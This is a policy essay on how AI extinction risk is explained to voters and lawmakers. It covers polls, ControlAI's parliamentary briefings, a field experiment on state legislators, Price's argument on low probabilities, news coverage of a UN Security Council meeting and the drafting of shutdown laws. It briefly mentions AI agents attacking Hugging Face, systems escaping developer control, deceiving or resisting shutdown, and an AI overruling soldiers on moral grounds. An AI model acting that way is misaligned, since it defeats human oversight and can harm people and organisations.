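Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction and left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is harsh, since AI could still be a voter's third issue, but the poll shows that people can expect extinction from AI without making it a top political priority. By October, 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it eleventh of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

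Job loss still ranks far above extinction among people's worries about AI, as it did in the MaxDiff test. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 that asked about several risks separately. The share who saw a "high risk" was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for human extinction. A third of the country is still a large audience for the direct claim, and extinction's low place in a ranking would not have shown that.

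Hacking wasn't among the six themes of 2025, and its place at the top may be partly due to the summer's news. It complicates the choice between present harms and catastrophe because AI systems already do it and it is easy to picture, but it is also part of how a capable system might escape control. A new MaxDiff test that included a message about the Hugging Face incident would show whether extinction still comes last when it is paired with an example.

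Present harms also have limited political force. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 2026 elections, according to exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made them central to their campaigns. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also said they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

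## Explaining the risk to policymakers

Voters expect politicians who hear of a possible catastrophe to act, but politicians have very little time to check whether the warning is sound. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that a British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An office like that won't read the 130 pages of the International AI Safety Report, and may not read the three-page summary either.

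Politicians also need to know what they can do about the risk. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian interrupting her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps much earlier in the conversation.

Policymakers' decisions depend on which danger they have in mind. At a roundtable of a US House subcommittee in April 2026, one member worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another asked whether to outlaw pornographic fakes of real people. A third feared that an AI system might stop US forces from using lethal force because it judged this immoral, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Each worry calls for a different law. The third is close to loss of control, since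 a machine would be overruling people, but a policymaker with that worry might just ask for more obedient weapons.

Voters and companies both put pressure on these decisions. SecurityWeek reported that the law professor Spencer Overton told lawmakers, "Constituents are looking for you, not for companies, to step up". But companies get far more meetings. Official records list at least 314 AI-related meetings between the industry and Britain's technology ministry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Industry voices outnumbered all others there by almost nine to one. The post's two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge that ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. The industry does not always ask for less regulation, as the Anthropic case below shows.

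### An experiment on state legislators

The best direct evidence on legislators comes from *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), a preregistered field experiment that tested people during their ordinary work instead of in a survey. In late 2021, the researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar.

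The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background on the think tank. Each of these three kinds came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. One of the stories described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers then counted how many people clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

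Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28%, and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information, even on such a technical subject. Offices were as interested in ethics as in economics, regardless of party.

These increases are relative and may be small in absolute terms. If 5% of the control offices responded, expert information would have raised the share to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%. With about 2,400 offices per group, the margin of error on that 0.3-point difference would be about 1.4 points, so the experiment could not have shown which worked better.

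The study measured only attention. Someone who clicks on a link may misunderstand or disagree with the linked material, and in many offices a staffer probably did the clicking. None of the emails that Schiff and Schiff describe was about a catastrophe, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. Still, the study suggests that a briefing can open with a concrete case without losing readers who want facts.

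Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more. Staffing and session length were not randomly assigned, so something else about those states may explain the difference, but offices with spare staff plausibly read more email. An organisation that relies on written briefings will therefore mostly reach legislators with more staff, who need the briefings least.

A briefing can influence many legislators who never read it. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study of legislators who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually sponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. If one trusted member understands loss of control, a dozen others may vote accordingly, though they would presumably also follow a member who had misunderstood it.

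### What ControlAI reports from Parliament

ControlAI's reports on its own work describe conversations about extinction itself, but ControlAI is an advocate and the reports have no control group. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff and asked them to support a short public statement. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by the end of that period. According to lgonza, 125 had signed by May 2026, and about 48.5% of those who had not yet supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

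Staffers and MPs warned ControlAI at the start that "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." They were wrong, since people did sign, but without a control group nobody can tell whether a milder word would have attracted more signatures or fewer.

It is also unclear what the signatories believe. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. It then claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It gives no probability and doesn't explain how people could lose control of AI. García Martínez treats a signature as proof that a lawmaker understands and cares about the issue. Signing in public takes more commitment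 than ticking a box in a survey, but a busy politician could sign because a colleague had. A signature also doesn't mean support for the prohibition ControlAI wants, because the statement doesn't mention one.

The 48.5% figure probably overstates the effect of a briefing on the average MP, since MPs who agree to a meeting about AI are likely to be more open to the message. News about AI was also spreading during the same months, and García Martínez thinks deepfakes and the pace of AI development helped. ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which MPs to invite first, then comparing their signatures and parliamentary questions with those of MPs not yet invited.

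She begins with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and its list of signatories, because she lacks the authority to make the claim on her own. Tests on the public suggest a different approach. Expert opinion did worst of the arguments AI Impacts tested, and conservatives in Engagious's groups did not trust warnings from company heads. Some parliamentarians are suspicious too, and tell her that the companies are exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. But in a meeting, unlike in a leaflet, she can respond to the particular doubt someone raises, in this case by replying that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up valuable shares.

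The accounts are also among the few sources on what politicians misunderstand. Some assumed a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. García Martínez recalls one who thought a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, because "That is what boards are for!" Many were surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. She recommends lines politicians can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built", which conveys how training differs from ordinary programming but doesn't cover goals.

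### Price's low bar for large disasters

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A policymaker who asks how likely a catastrophe is will hear answers from almost zero to almost certain, and may decide to wait until the experts agree, which Price thinks is a mistake. He would like his title to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people could hold officials and editors to the principle.

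The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. If a government investigates any danger with an expected loss of at least ten deaths, the probability needed to justify an investigation falls as the possible death toll rises.

| Possible disaster | Deaths if it happens | Probability at which the government investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Coach crash | 50 | 1 in 5 |
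| Dam failure | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemic | 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Human extinction | 8.3 billion | 1 in 830 million |

The last row counts only people alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations would set the bar lower still.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before the launch that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. The example suits Price's purpose because the people who dismissed the warning were well qualified.

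For AI, Price proposes commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI system that could threaten the species. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths would be 830.

One objection is that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities for AI. Price replies that in this respect AI differs from other risks only in degree. *Challenger*'s engineers had no large statistical trials either. Officials routinely work with rough, disputed estimates from experts, and they can't avoid this by waiting for better numbers, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

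Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that tiny probabilities would then justify anything. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If you give the threat even a one in a billion chance of being real, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that officials should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% support his second point. Even 0.01%, the upper limit Yann LeCun gave, is a thousand times higher than Price's aviation standard.

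This answer works only for people who give the experts' numbers some weight. A sceptic who thinks the numbers are guesses will not be persuaded by their size. The answer also works better as a case for investigating the risk than for regulating AI. Once officials compare measures by expected loss, a rule that is claimed to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving 8,300 lives, and nobody could check whether it had lowered the risk at all. Rules also have drawbacks, and an opponent could use the same arithmetic to claim that slowing AI down would delay a cure for the next pandemic.

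Price's aviation standard goes further than his slogan. No developer could show that a new system had less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, so enforcing the standard would in effect ban any system that anyone seriously suspected could cause it. Some people want such a ban, but a committee can agree that the danger deserves hearings, tests and a research budget without supporting one.

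### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed-door briefing for members of Congress with Hinton and two other speakers, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, spoke about the dangers of AI at a United Nations Security Council meeting that France had convened during the General Assembly. Because that meeting was public, readers can trace a warning from the speaker's words to the headlines and the proposed measures.

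"If managed poorly", Amodei told the council, "AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole". The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes the sentence from a Reuters report. It contains a condition ("if managed poorly") and a hedge ("could"), and the headlines treated them differently:

- KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council* continues "that it could be a risk to all humanity". The condition is missing, and a warning from one company head has become a warning from several.
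- n-tv's *Anthropic-Chef warnt vor KI als "Risiko für gesamte Menschheit"* (2026) has neither the condition nor the hedge. In English, the Anthropic chief warns of AI as a "risk for all of humanity".
- Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*, also left out both. He described the meeting as an emergency session, though it took place during the yearly gathering of world leaders.
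- Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, put a proposed ban on AI bioweapons in the headline and left out the risk to humanity.

Lack of space doesn't fully explain the missing condition, since the line below The Times of Israel's headline reported in only nine words that "poorly managed systems could threaten humanity".

A minister might conclude from the German headline alone that AI is dangerous no matter what anyone does, or from Stanciuc's alone that Amodei was speaking about germs.

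Reporters also changed the category of risk. Amodei warned about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and about models becoming too capable for their developers to control. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* calls these "two existential threats", but Amodei does not use the word "existential" in the passages it quotes. An engineered disease could kill millions without threatening humanity's survival.

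The measures he proposed, which appear in Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating*, were much narrower than the warning. Negotiators would still have to define something in each.

| Measure Amodei proposed | What negotiators would have to define |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | When ordinary help with biology becomes help with a weapon |
| Ways to assess the most capable models and verify other states' commitments | What a foreign inspector may see |
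| Common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse | Which result counts as a failure |
| A system for notifying other countries of AI incidents | How serious an incident has to be |

Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, and the ban fits that plan because hardly any government will defend germ warfare. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. The Convention has no inspection system, so verification would add more than the ban would. The ban also addresses only misuse. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, only the testing standards and the notification system would help much, and those are harder to summarize in a headline.

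The other speakers drew different lessons from the same events. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the council about the attack by OpenAI's agents, which campaigners use as an example of loss of control. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI". His company had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A diplomat could conclude either that AI needs stricter controls or that defenders need freer access to it.

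According to The Indian Express, the American reply was about who should have authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and wanted the council to share good practice and leave regulation to individual countries. China's ambassador called for closer cooperation. In the remarks quoted, neither disputed that AI could be dangerous or questioned how likely a catastrophe was. A clearer explanation of loss of control might therefore have changed little at the meeting, because a government can accept the danger and still refuse to let an international body deal with it.

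### Writing an uncertain danger into law

People must be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to them. Fixed thresholds work well for this because a company can count the computing operations it uses in training, and a court can count the deaths in an incident. But nobody knows where the danger from AI begins. Falling just below a computing threshold does not make a model safe, and a threshold for deaths or damage is met only after the harm has happened.

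Broader wording can cover dangers that the drafters didn't foresee. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment, NC12, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". As lgonza summarises the definition, such an emergency is a situation with a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life. By May the House of Commons had not considered the amendment.

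The definition specifies outcomes but not causes, so it would cover a terrorist attack, an accident or a system that had escaped control. The minister would not have to determine which it was during the emergency. This avoids the kind of dispute that arose over the categories "accident" and "misuse".

But the minister would have to judge what counts as a "reasonable likelihood". Most people would probably not use that phrase for a 1% chance, although a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. A court that read the phrase in its ordinary sense could block a shutdown that Price's principle would support, while a loose reading could let a minister shut down a company's data centre on a rumour. Specifying a number wouldn't help much, since nobody could prove that the chance was 1% rather than 0.1%.

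The Hugging Face attack would have been a difficult case. It harmed one company and caused no large-scale disruption, so it probably would not have counted as an emergency on its own. Whether it made a much larger disaster reasonably likely depends on whether people could still stop more capable agents, which researchers dispute.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei suggested a mixture of precise and open wording. Outside testers would have to check new models for named dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could block a model's release if it was found to "present unacceptable risks", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Companies would know which tests they faced, but not which results would be bad enough to block a release. The word "unacceptable" would also be confusing in Europe, where the EU's AI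 Act already applies it to banned uses of AI.

Drafters could require stronger evidence for some powers than for others. A duty to test a model or report an escape costs a company fairly little, so a law could impose it on slight suspicion, much as Price recommends. Shutting down a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks, so the law could require stronger evidence and an early review by a judge. Legislators could then vote for the reporting duty without first agreeing on the probability of extinction, and the reports would give them better evidence for deciding when a minister may order a shutdown.
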